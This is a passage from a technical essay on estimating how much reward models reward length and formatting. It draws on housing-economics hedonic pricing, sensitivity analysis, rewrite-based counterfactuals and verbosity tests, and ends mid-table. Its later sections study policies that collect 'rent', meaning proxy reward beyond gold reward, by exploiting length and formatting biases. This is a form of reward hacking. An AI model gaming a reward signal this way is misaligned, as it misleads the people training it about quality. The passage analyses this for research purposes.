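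The PRISM length price of 5.56 points has a standard error of 0.31 and about 21,000 degrees of freedom, which gives a robustness value of roughly 12% if the standard error is an ordinary least-squares one. But the omitted quality need not be equally related to length and ratings. If its correlation with length is 0.5 after accounting for the other attributes, it would need to explain only 4.5% of the remaining variation in ratings to remove the length price entirely. For comparison, the twelve measured attributes together explained about 8% of the variation left after the model and position constants. If the correlation is 0.2, the omitted quality would need to explain 36%. If it is as low as 0.085, the correlation between helpfulness and length in HelpSteer2, even an omitted variable that explained all the remaining variation could not remove the length price.

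That comparison suggests that PRISM's raters do prefer length itself, but it uses a correlation from another dataset, and that correlation was not computed within prompts. Cinelli and Hazlett also warn that informal comparisons with measured variables can mislead, because the omitted variable distorts the estimates for those variables too. They provide formal bounds for such comparisons.

### The isolated effect of a text attribute

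So far quality has been a single number, but a response has many properties that could affect its score. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) divides a text into one attribute of interest, either present or absent, and everything else. The isolated effect is the average change in a reader's reaction when the attribute switches from absent to present while the distribution of the rest of the text stays the same. The paper contrasts this with the natural effect, which also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. Humorous film scripts, for example, also tend to be optimistic, so the natural effect of humor includes part of the effect of optimism.

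Their method assumes that nothing outside the text affects both the attribute and the reaction. This assumption is reasonable when researchers assign texts to readers at random, and it suits reward models well because a score depends only on the prompt and the response. Applying the method to length would require turning length into a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a response has more than 300 words.

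The analyst first turns the rest of the text into a list of numbers z, such as counts of words in various categories or an embedding. One model, g, predicts the reaction from the attribute and z. Another predicts the probability that a text with a given z has the attribute. The estimate combines them:

τ̂ = average of [g(1, z) − g(0, z)] + average of w × [Y − g(a, z)].

Y is the observed reaction, and a is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is 1/P(a = 1 | z) for texts with the attribute and −1/P(a = 0 | z) for texts without it. The second average corrects errors in g, giving the most weight to texts whose value of a is rare for their z, such as a long response of a kind that is nearly always short. The estimate is unbiased if either g's predictions or the weights are correct.

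Neither will be exactly right if z leaves something out. Lin and colleagues adapt a general result on omitted variables to bound the bias:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

σ² is the average squared error of g, which they use to measure fidelity, or how well z and the attribute predict the reaction. ν² is the average squared weight, which measures overlap, or how far texts with and without the attribute share the same values of z. Smaller is better for both. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the missing information would add to the predictions and to the weights.

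Their robustness value, which differs from Cinelli and Hazlett's, is |τ̂|/(σν). If C_Y × C_D is below this value, the missing information cannot change the sign of the effect.

A richer z usually improves fidelity and worsens overlap. Suppose a few word categories don't predict whether a response is long, so the probability that it is long is always 0.5. Every weight is then 2 or −2, and ν = 2. An embedding might predict length so well that the probability is always 0.98 or 0.02. A few texts then get weights of 50 or −50, and ν rises to 7.1. For the bound to stay the same, σ would have to fall by 72%, so the embedding would have to explain about 92% of the variance in scores that the word categories left unexplained.

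### Tests on reviews and weight-loss posts

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" vote counts, so they knew the true effect of each word category. They generated the counts from ten categories in a standard word dictionary, including home-related words and internet slang, and added noise. The data came in five parts of 1,000 reviews each. They treated one category at a time as the attribute of interest and used between two and nine of the others as z.

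As more categories were added to z, the estimates generally moved toward the truth, though for several attributes only after the fifth category. Fidelity improved, overlap worsened, and the robustness value rose on balance. In a harder version, where votes were a nonlinear function of the categories, this pattern did not hold for internet slang. Its robustness value was steady up to six categories, then fell sharply as the estimate began to move away from the truth, so using every available category was not the best choice in that case.

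The other test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, in five parts of 1,012 posts. Lin and colleagues tested whether people taking tirzepatide were more likely to lose over 5% of their body weight, using a clinical trial's result as the reference. They compared 11 versions of z, from word counts to embeddings from four language models. All 11 confidence intervals included both the trial's result and zero, so the test cannot show which version was most accurate.

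The diagnostics were more informative. The MPNet embedding had far worse overlap than any other version. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved overlap with little loss of fidelity and moved the estimate into the trial's confidence interval. The same happened with another embedding, RoBERTa. Two much simpler descriptions had the highest robustness values: seven facts about each writer that GPT-3.5 had extracted from the post, and a set of dictionary categories scored with the help of a language model. However, several estimates of ν² were negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues suspect noise. The negative estimates make the robustness values in this test less dependable.

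For an audit of length, these results favor a short list of relevant properties, or a compressed embedding, over a full embedding. Poor overlap is also less damaging if the analyst estimates only what the long responses would have scored had they been short, because this requires short counterparts for every kind of long response but not long counterparts for every kind of short response. The analyst must still decide what belongs in z, including whether to hold the amount of information in a response fixed. That decision depends on what "the effect of length" is supposed to mean.

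## Which effect of length the data can identify

Suppose a chatbot explains in 150 words why car batteries fail in cold weather. A 300-word version could restate the same explanation, or it could add how to test the battery and when to replace it. We could also ask the chatbot again until it writes a 300-word answer. A reward model may score these three versions very differently, so "the effect of length on the score" can mean at least three things.

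| Question | Comparison | What changes besides word count |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward model pay for empty words? | An answer with and without padding | Repetition, relevance, density of information |
| Does it pay for added detail? | An answer with and without extra true information | Information, perhaps focus |
| Do long answers score higher than short ones? | Long and short answers that a model wrote to the same prompt | Anything that tends to go with length |

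Extra words always have some content, so no comparison changes only the word count. An estimated effect of length therefore means little until the analyst specifies what the extra words contain.

### Total and direct effects

Suppose that each doubling of length brings four more facts on average, that each fact adds 0.10 to the score, and that doubling the length without adding facts lowers the score by 0.05. A regression on length alone gives a coefficient of −0.05 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.35 per doubling, which is the total effect of length. A regression that also includes the number of facts gives −0.05, the direct effect. The difference, 0.40, is the indirect effect. Statisticians call the number of facts a mediator because this part of the effect passes through it.

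Both regressions are correct, but they estimate different effects. The total effect predicts how scores will change if a developer tells the policy to write twice as much and it adds the kind of content it usually does, while the direct effect predicts how they will change if the policy learns to pad. Controlling for information removes most of the benefit of extra words, so a length coefficient near zero doesn't show that length makes no difference to the score.

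The sum is the same as in the omitted-variable formula, where the missing attribute's contribution counted as bias. Whether it is bias here depends on how the responses were produced. If a developer asks for longer answers and the model adds facts to fill them, the facts are a consequence of length and belong in the total effect. But if the model writes more because it happens to recall more, the facts are a cause of length, and asking for more words would not have produced them. Both cases can produce the same scores and attributes, which is a good reason to vary length through instructions instead of relying on the lengths a model chooses.

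Varying length at random gives an unbiased estimate of the total effect, but not necessarily of the direct effect. Suppose that at any requested length, the better attempts contain more facts and explain them more clearly, and the clarity adds 0.05 to the score for each extra fact. The analyst can count facts but can't measure clarity. Among answers with the same number of facts, the shorter ones come from the better attempts, so they are clearer. The regression attributes their clarity to brevity and estimates a direct effect of −0.25 per doubling of length instead of −0.05. It also estimates that each fact adds 0.15 to the score instead of 0.10. The total effect is still −0.25 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.35.

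Mediation also complicates labeling length as simply good or bad. Lamparth and colleagues call an attribute spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the other measured attributes are known. Length can reflect several mechanisms at once, so this test may classify all of it as relevant, including padding. They note that dividing it more finely requires interventions, gold labels or stronger assumptions about the data.

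### Repetition and detail in a judge's choices

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to divide win rates on AlpacaEval in this way. They assume that the quality a judge perceives has two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in a response, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the response one could not predict from the instruction.

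A version of GPT-4 both wrote the baseline answers and judged the comparisons. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the desirability of GPT-4's answers while keeping the information mass about the same. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 was asked to fill with broad, unrelated details did much worse than the baseline, as did deliberately illogical and toxic ones. Asking for logical answers raised the win rate.

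In another experiment, they asked only for more or less information. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with the baseline, and detailed answers won 65.8%. So this judge rewarded detail and penalized two kinds of padding. Both kinds were crude, however, and a tripled answer is easy to spot. The result is weak evidence about subtler padding, such as restating the question or closing with a summary.

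Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges and compared them with its original answers, which averaged 364 words. Because the instruction set the length, the results are close to the total effect of length.

| Requested words | Average words | Entropy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
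| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The win rate peaked at around 700 words and then fell, although entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but it means that desirability depends on length, contrary to its definition. Length then affects the judge through at least two channels, and entropy measures only one of them. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the detail is true, since this scheme counts correctness as part of desirability.

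Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, original and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. They call this length bias, but they also say the detailed answers contained more information, so some or all of the difference may have been deserved. To measure how words that add no information affect the score, one would have to score the tripled or padded answers with the same reward models.

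### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues propose a benchmark called AdapAlpaca, which uses the five sets of answers as references. It compares a 250-word answer with a reference of 200 to 400 words, a 500-word answer with one of 400 to 600 words, and so on. They tested it with votes from 25 people who work in technology and know language models well. The table shows win rates for answers that GPT-4 wrote under three prompts.

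| Prompt asked for | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

At matched length, the judge's win rates were within about a point of people's. Hu and colleagues argue that the length-controlled win rate is much less reliable because it differs from people's votes by up to 24 points. But those votes compared answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled rate estimates preferences at equal length. Compared with people's votes at matched length, it is off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The 9.5-point error is still serious, because people clearly preferred those answers at similar length and the correction removed their whole advantage.

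When the references were of similar length, the detailed answers' lead over an even split fell from 11.6 points to 6.0. The longer references also contained more information, so the 5.6-point drop doesn't measure the value of empty words. Matching on length shows which answer makes better use of a given number of words, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of length, which hardly varies within a pair. The matching is also loose enough that a 40-word answer could face a 190-word reference, which may be one reason the concise answers still did badly.

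Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to check how much of the improvement from preference training remains when responses are similar in length. They tested TÜLU 2, a family of openly available models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Responses were about 80 words longer after DPO. The win rate for the three model sizes rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the usual baseline, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points at matched length. Most of the improvement measured by the judge therefore did not depend on comparison with shorter answers.

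### Rosen's second stage

An analyst may estimate one of these effects well for a reward model and still not know what the raters who labeled the training data wanted. Housing economists have the same difficulty inferring buyers' tastes from prices.

Rosen proposed a two-stage method for estimating demand, meaning how much a given household would pay for another room if it had more rooms or fewer. The analyst first regresses house prices on characteristics and uses the resulting price schedule to calculate the implicit price of one more room for each house sold. The analyst then relates these implicit prices to the number of rooms each household bought and to its income, age and education. A corresponding equation describes the sellers.

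Sales data are enough for the first stage. The second needs further assumptions because a sale reveals only one point on a household's demand curve, where its willingness to pay for another room equals the room's implicit price. If one family buys five rooms and another buys eight, the schedule doesn't show what the first family would have paid for an eighth room. Rosen identified an exception, which is that the schedule reveals buyers' tastes if all buyers have the same tastes and only the sellers differ. If all sellers are alike, it reveals their costs.

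Brown and Rosen (1982), in *On the Estimation of Structural Hedonic Price Models*, warned of serious identification problems in the second stage (this Rosen is Harvey, not Sherwin). Brown (1983), in *Structural Estimation in Implicit Markets*, works through an extreme case. Suppose, for example, the first stage finds that z rooms contribute 50z − 2z² thousand dollars to a house's price. The implicit price of another room is then 50 − 4z, or $30,000 at five rooms and $18,000 at eight. The analyst regresses this implicit price on the number of rooms and household income. Because the analyst calculated the price from the number of rooms alone, the regression gives an intercept of 50, a slope of −4, an income coefficient of zero and a perfect fit, whatever the families want. Someone could easily mistake the −4 for the slope of demand.

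A perfect fit would alert most researchers to the problem. Brown worried more about milder cases, in which the second-stage estimates are only pulled toward the first-stage coefficients. One possible example is Harrison and Rubinfeld's 1978 study of the demand for clean air. They calculated willingness to pay from pollution levels and house values, then regressed it on pollution and income. House values and incomes had a correlation of 0.82 in their data, so Brown suspected that the regression had largely reproduced the formula used to calculate willingness to pay.

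Another difficulty is that buyers choose the implicit price along with the house. Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim (2004), in *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models*, credit Epple (1987), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets: Estimating Demand and Supply Functions for Differentiated Products*, and Bartik (1987), in *The Estimation of Demand Parameters in Hedonic Price Models*, among others, with pointing this out. A family with an unrecorded taste for space buys a larger house, which has a different implicit price, so the number of rooms is correlated with the error in the demand equation. Economists would normally look for an instrument, a variable that affects supply but is unrelated to buyers' tastes. Builders' costs fail this test because families who love space tend to buy from builders who can provide it cheaply, which makes the costs correlated with the families' unrecorded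 tastes.

Ekeland and colleagues reply that the second stage fails in Brown's example because the implicit price is a straight line, like the demand equation. They show that this is a special case, which arises in a model where preferences and technology are quadratic and the differences among buyers and among sellers follow normal distributions. When they gave 10% of the weight to a second normal distribution, the line became a curve. In general, the curvature of the price schedule is a weighted average of the curvatures on the two sides of the market. It therefore usually differs from both, which makes it possible to estimate tastes from a single market. Nonlinear functions of the buyers' own recorded traits can then serve as instruments.

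Their proof covers one characteristic and assumes that the recorded and unrecorded parts of taste enter the equations additively and are unrelated in the population. *Single Market Nonparametric Identification of Multi-Attribute Hedonic Equilibrium Models* (Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to several characteristics by restricting the shape of preferences. Brown had also thought one market could be enough, but generally preferred data from several. Using several markets requires assuming that similar people have the same tastes in each one.

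### From a reward model's slope to what raters valued

Reward models have no sellers, so Epple and Bartik's problem of buyers sorting themselves among builders doesn't carry over. A reward model is also closer to tastes in one respect than a house price is, because developers fit it directly to people's choices. But Brown's problem does have a counterpart. The imaginary reward model adds a constant amount of reward per log word, so its implicit price for one more word falls with length. This decline comes entirely from the decision to use a logarithm. A second regression, of these implicit prices on length, would therefore add no evidence about raters, though it might appear to show that they value extra words less as answers get longer.

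Differences among raters also affect how the slope can be interpreted. Suppose that 60% of raters choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time when their lengths differ by one log unit, and the other 40% choose the shorter one just as often. Together they choose the longer answer in 54.6% of cases, so a reward model fitted to their choices will have a length weight of about 0.19 per log unit, although each rater's own weight is either 1 or −1. The slope could describe an individual rater only if all raters had the same tastes, as in Rosen's exception.

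Even if the slope on length matched every rater's preferences, it would not show how much length should count, because raters can mistake length for accuracy, as PRISM's participants may have done. If raters value a one-unit increase in log word count at 0.40 and careful fact-checking supports only 0.10, a reward model that adds 0.40 matches the raters' standard but overvalues length by 0.30 by the fact-checkers'. The analyst has to choose a standard from outside the reward model.

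The two prices in the subtraction must also refer to the same effect of length. In the example with facts, the total effect is 0.35 per doubling and the direct effect is −0.05. Suppose the gold reward is identical to the proxy, but the analyst controls for facts only in the gold regression. The estimated excess price is then 0.35 − (−0.05) = 0.40, when it should be zero.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

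Many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't resolve this. For example, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change which response to a prompt is preferred. These constants don't affect the estimated effect of length among responses to the same prompt, but they mean we can't tell from the data whether questions that call for long answers deserve higher scores.

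The scale of the scores is also partly a matter of convention. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, and the scale estimated from choice frequencies depends on how consistently raters choose, as in the pairwise regression. Training under a KL penalty is sensitive to this scale, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β. If the original scores would triple one response's odds relative to another's, the doubled scores would multiply them by nine.

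The excess price of length, which is the proxy's coefficient on log word count minus the gold reward's, has the same ambiguity. Suppose the coefficient is 0.40 for a proxy whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.10 for a gold reward whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw excess is 0.30, but after dividing each coefficient by its reward's standard deviation, both are 0.20 and the excess is zero. Standardizing is usually more sensible, but preference data can't confirm that one standard deviation means the same amount of quality under both rewards.

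Comparisons may also fail to show which of two correlated attributes the raters cared about. If length always increases in proportion to detail in the training data, raters who want only detail and raters who want only length will choose the same answers. A reward model trained on those choices will still score a long answer with little detail, but no rater judged one, so the score isn't evidence of what raters wanted. To find that out, someone has to show raters long answers with little detail next to short, detailed ones and record which they choose.

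## Pricing an attribute by editing the response

Housing economists could never be sure they had controlled for every relevant variable, so many of them turned to natural experiments, in which one characteristic differs between houses for reasons unrelated to their other characteristics. Researchers who study reward models can run the experiment themselves by changing an attribute of a response and scoring it again, but it is difficult to change only that attribute.

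### Natural experiments in the housing market

*Do Better Schools Matter?* (Black, 1997) used 22,679 house sales in three Massachusetts counties to estimate how much parents pay for better elementary schools. A regression with controls for the house, the neighborhood, school spending and property taxes estimated that parents pay 4.5% more for a house where test scores are 5% higher. Black suspected that this estimate was too high, because good schools tend to be in neighborhoods that are pleasant in ways a census doesn't record. Conscientious neighbors, for example, may improve both the school and the neighborhood.

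Black then compared houses close to, and on opposite sides of, the lines that determine which school within a district a child attends. These houses have the same tax rate and nearly the same surroundings. The regression gave each boundary its own constant, which removed whatever the two sides had in common, as a prompt effect does for responses to one prompt. The price of 5% higher scores fell to 2.1%, or $3,948 for an average house. In the published version, Black (1999), the estimate is 2.5%. Roughly half of the original estimate therefore came from something other than the school. The premium was also smaller for houses with one or two bedrooms, where fewer children live.

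For air quality, the correction went the other way. Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, used the US Clean Air Act, which imposed strict rules on polluters in counties where airborne particulates exceeded a federal ceiling. Pollution fell in those counties and house prices rose. Using the rules as an instrument, they estimated that a 10% fall in particulates raises house values by roughly 2% to 3.5%. Conventional regressions sometimes had the wrong sign, linking dirtier air to higher prices, which could happen if polluted counties also have more jobs. In the working-paper version, Chay and Greenstone (1998) found that the conventional estimates varied across specifications, while the instrumental ones were much larger and stable.

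Missing variables had inflated the estimated price of schools and hidden the price of clean air, so no standard discount would have corrected both regressions. But natural experiments exist for only a few characteristics, and Banzhaf (2019), in *Difference-in-Differences Hedonics*, warns that their estimates are hard to interpret as buyers' willingness to pay.

### Rewriting a response twice

To make a response more helpful or more cheerful, researchers ask a language model to rewrite it, because deleting characters can't do this. The rewriter usually changes other things too, such as spelling and tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by rewriting each response twice.

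The method treats the attribute as either present or absent. Let R(y) be the score of response y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y that add and remove the attribute. For a response that has the attribute, the possible comparisons are as follows.

| Estimator | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Naive | Average score of all responses with the attribute, minus the average of all those without it |
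| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) |

The double-rewrite estimator removes the attribute, puts it back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites without using the original's. If the rewriter always corrects spelling, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels. For a response without the attribute, the estimator adds the attribute first and then removes it.

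In one example, a badly misspelled film review scored −7.6. When asked to change the opening so that it no longer began with a vowel, GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the initial vowel and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

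Averaging the change in reward over responses that have the attribute gives the loss from removing it, and averaging over responses that lack it gives the gain from adding it. The loss and the gain can differ in size. For instance, if extra length matters less as answers grow, short answers gain more from doubling than long ones do.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimator is unbiased under two assumptions. One is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other is that the reward is a sum in which the attributes disturbed by rewriting have a separate term, B. Without the assumption about direction, the estimator has

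bias = (average B after adding the attribute) − (average B after removing it).

Spelling corrections cancel because GPT-4o makes them in both directions. If it added a list whenever it made an answer longer and removed the list whenever it made the answer shorter, the list's effect on the reward would remain in the estimate. If the reward isn't additive, the estimator measures the attribute's effect in polished text, which may differ from its effect in the originals. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

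They tested the method on film reviews, where the effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of misspelled words. As that share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They also tested the length effect with a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since its score should depend on whether a review is positive and not on how long it is. They selected reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate of the length effect followed this correlation, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed flat. But a classifier that ignores length probably ignores added explanation too, so the test can't show whether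 GPT-4o changes the amount of information when it changes the length.

### Is length bias mostly an artifact?

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also reconsider a reward model trained to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length. By their estimate, it had improved less than it first appeared and may have started to penalize complexity.

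The naive estimator is a weak baseline. It has no prompt effects or controls, so its estimate of the effect of length also includes differences between prompts and the effects of everything else that goes with long answers. A gap between the two estimates shows that the naive one was badly confounded, but a within-prompt regression might also have removed part of that gap.

The rewrites can also change more than length. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else", which is impossible to follow literally. One original answer from ELI5, a set of Reddit explanations, listed "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives. GPT-4o's longer version explained the point. When GPT-4o shortened that version, it kept an explanation, missing from the original, that the drives are smaller and suit compact devices. The original scored 0.134, the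 longer version 0.174 and the shortened version 0.163. The single-rewrite estimate is 0.040 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.010. Some of the 0.030 difference between the estimates is polish, but some may be the value of the added explanation.

Reber and colleagues print scores for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, including this one. When the original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher in only five, by an average of 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate an effect, but in this sample the score gap between longer and shorter versions depends heavily on which texts are compared.

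The estimates also depend on how much the length changes, because they measure the difference in reward between long and short answers, not the reward per word. Suppose a reward model adds 0.40 per unit of log word count. If natural long answers have 300 words and short ones 100, length accounts for a difference of 0.44. If a rewriter lengthens a 100-word answer only to 150 words, the difference is 0.16, even though the reward per unit of log word count is the same.

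The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Reber and colleagues suggest. For these reward models, most of the raw reward gap between long and short answers did not come from saying similar things in more words. Some of it may still have come from the information that comes with length, and whether the models reward that information too much depends on what it is worth.

### Deleting headings and list markers

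Formatting is easier to edit because a program can remove it without a language model. Wang and colleagues calculate the counterfactual price of attribute k as

pₖ = average of [z(x, y) − z(x, y₋ₖ)],

where z is the standardized reward and y₋ₖ is the response with attribute k deleted. Nothing gets polished, so there is no need for a second rewrite.

They also checked that this measure detects known changes in price. They retrained copies of their reward model on pairs of original and edited responses, with labels adjusted to raise or lower the reward for headings and bold text, list markers, or both. On responses from the policies under study, all 16 measured price changes had the intended sign, and 15 were at least three times the background noise. The check is somewhat circular, because the training pairs used the same kind of deletion as the measurement. It confirms that deletion prices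 respond when a reward model changes, but not that they match how much the model rewards headings in naturally written text.

The joint deletion described earlier shows a limit of these prices. The table adds the gold reward, with all figures in standard deviations.

| Deleted | Drop in proxy reward | Drop in gold reward | Proxy minus gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold text | 0.174 | 0.313 | −0.139 |
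| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 | −0.016 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 | +0.269 |

The drops in proxy reward from removing each kind of formatting separately add up to less than half the drop from removing both, so an additive price list can't describe this reward model. A list that fits needs three entries: 0.457 for headings and bold text alone, 0.311 for list markers alone, and a deduction of 0.283 when a response has both.

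The excess price of headings changes sign when the list markers are removed first. In the first row, removing only the headings lowers the gold reward more than the proxy, so the proxy appears to under-reward headings. But once the list markers are gone, removing the headings lowers the proxy by 0.457 and the gold reward by only 0.172, an excess price of +0.285. A developer who measured only the single deletions might raise the reward for headings, although the proxy over-rewards the formatting as a whole.

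Part of the 0.485 may come from line breaks, which only the joint deletion removed. Deleting all the formatting lowers the gold reward less than deleting only the headings does, perhaps because plain paragraphs read better than a half-stripped list. Deleting both kinds of formatting while keeping the line breaks would help separate these effects.

The deletion price also covers removing all the formatting of one kind at once. A typical response in this experiment had about 16 headings and bold phrases, so 0.174 averages roughly 0.01 for each. Wang and colleagues expect one more heading on such a response to be worth less than this average.

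### Verbose answers to mathematics problems

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the effect of verbosity on grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made much longer and still be correct. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times. For each problem they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then asked the same model to make the correct solution at least two to three times longer, with more explanation and context but the same answer. The longer solutions averaged 477 words.

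Each reward model had to give the correct solution a higher score than the incorrect one. The table shows how often it did so.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
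| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The oldest model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long, but it usually preferred the correct one when that one was much longer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that length bias is mostly an artifact, at least for that model. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data chosen to discourage a preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected.

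A reader might reasonably prefer 171 words to 477 for such a problem, so some penalty for verbosity is defensible. But a correct solution shouldn't lose to a wrong one just because it is verbose, and with the newer models it often did. Length may not have been the only difference, though, because the small model that expanded each step was told to keep the final answer but could still have introduced a mistake. Lengthening the incorrect solutions, which stayed short in this test, would show whether the newer models penalize verbosity equally in right and wrong solutions.

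The same length penalty reverses more choices when the correct solution's lead is small, so changes in accuracy don't directly measure how much a model adds or subtracts for length. We can make a rough conversion if we assume that the differences in score between correct and incorrect solutions follow a normal distribution with a constant spread. The verbose solutions were 2.8 times as long, or about one log unit longer. Under this assumption, the older model adds about 1.0 standard deviation of those differences per log unit of length, and the newer models subtract between 0.2 and 0.7.

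On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, all five models' scores rise with length, with rank correlations of 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer ones. A model can therefore give longer responses higher scores across a benchmark and still lower a correct solution's score when the solution is made wordier. The benchmark correlations pool all prompts and include differences in quality. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses per prompt on several hundred other prompts, the within-prompt correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

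The penalty could also affect estimates of excess prices, because Wang and colleagues build their gold reward from two models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which also includes the three Skywork models in the table. If the gold reward penalizes useful explanation as well as padding, an excess price of length measured against it will be too high.

### What padding, elaborating, shortening and deleting measure

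Different edits can give different prices for length, even under the same reward model. In the earlier example, each fact adds 0.10 to the score, and doubling the length without new facts subtracts 0.05. The table shows five edits to an answer with eight facts.

| Edit | Change in score | Implied price of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|
| Double the length with padding | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Double it by elaborating, adding two facts | +0.15 | +0.15 |
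| Halve it by tightening, keeping every fact | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Halve it by summarizing, losing two facts | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Delete a random half, losing four facts | −0.35 | +0.35 |

In this example, the regression coefficient on length was 0.35 when the number of facts was left out and −0.05 when it was included. Estimates from the edits cover the same range, because each edit changes the number of facts by a different amount along with the length.

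The effect of padding on a reward model's score comes closest to a price for words alone, but none of the rewriting experiments in this section isolates it. Fein and colleagues asked for more explanation. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o only for length, but it added some explanation too. Hu and colleagues tripled answers with pure padding, but GPT-4 judged them, not a reward model.

Lengthening an answer and shortening one can give different prices for length. A good editor cuts the least useful sentences first, so the score falls by less per sentence than the average sentence contributes. Someone who lengthens an answer that already covers the main points can add only minor ones. Both edits therefore give a lower price for length than a comparison of naturally long and short answers, where the long ones may cover points that the short ones miss.

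Deleting a random sentence avoids relying on an editor's judgment. Wang and colleagues use this method to measure what they call the price of content, deleting only sentences that have none of the formatting they study. The average drop in score reflects sentences of ordinary usefulness, but it also includes any damage to the surrounding text. For example, the next sentence may begin with a "this" that no longer refers to anything.

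Deleting a heading can cause similar damage. People who write without headings usually add transitions, but a response whose headings were deleted by a program has neither. A regression mostly compares responses that nobody has edited this way, so its price for headings may be lower than the deletion price even if the regression omits no important variables. Deletion also removes every heading, while a regression relies on responses that differ by only a few.

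An analyst can check an edit by measuring what else it changed, such as the number of facts, headings and errors. A paraphrase of the same length can serve as a placebo, since any change in its score comes from the rewriting. If padding, elaboration and a within-prompt regression all show that added length raises the score, the reward model probably rewards length itself. If padding lowers the score and elaboration raises it, the model rewards what the extra words contain, and a correction that subtracts a fixed amount per word would penalize useful detail along with the padding.

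## How training responds to attribute prices

A developer who knows how much a reward model rewards length still has to work out how a policy will respond to training against that model. Two papers with the same lead author, Zixiao Wang, address this problem. *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, from October 2026, trained policies and then examined where their undeserved reward had come from. The forecasting paper, from November, deliberately changed the attribute prices and tried to predict the policy's response before training began.

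### How much of the rent comes with length

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy and a small Llama policy against a reward model from each family. The two reward models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was rent (proxy reward minus gold reward, in standard deviations).

Excess rent is the growth in average rent since the start of training. The length share is the slope of rent on log length times the growth in average log length, divided by excess rent. The slope comes from the earlier comparison of training runs at the same prompt and step.

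| Policy and reward model | Average tokens, start to end | Proxy reward per log unit of length | Gold reward per log unit of length | Length share of excess rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
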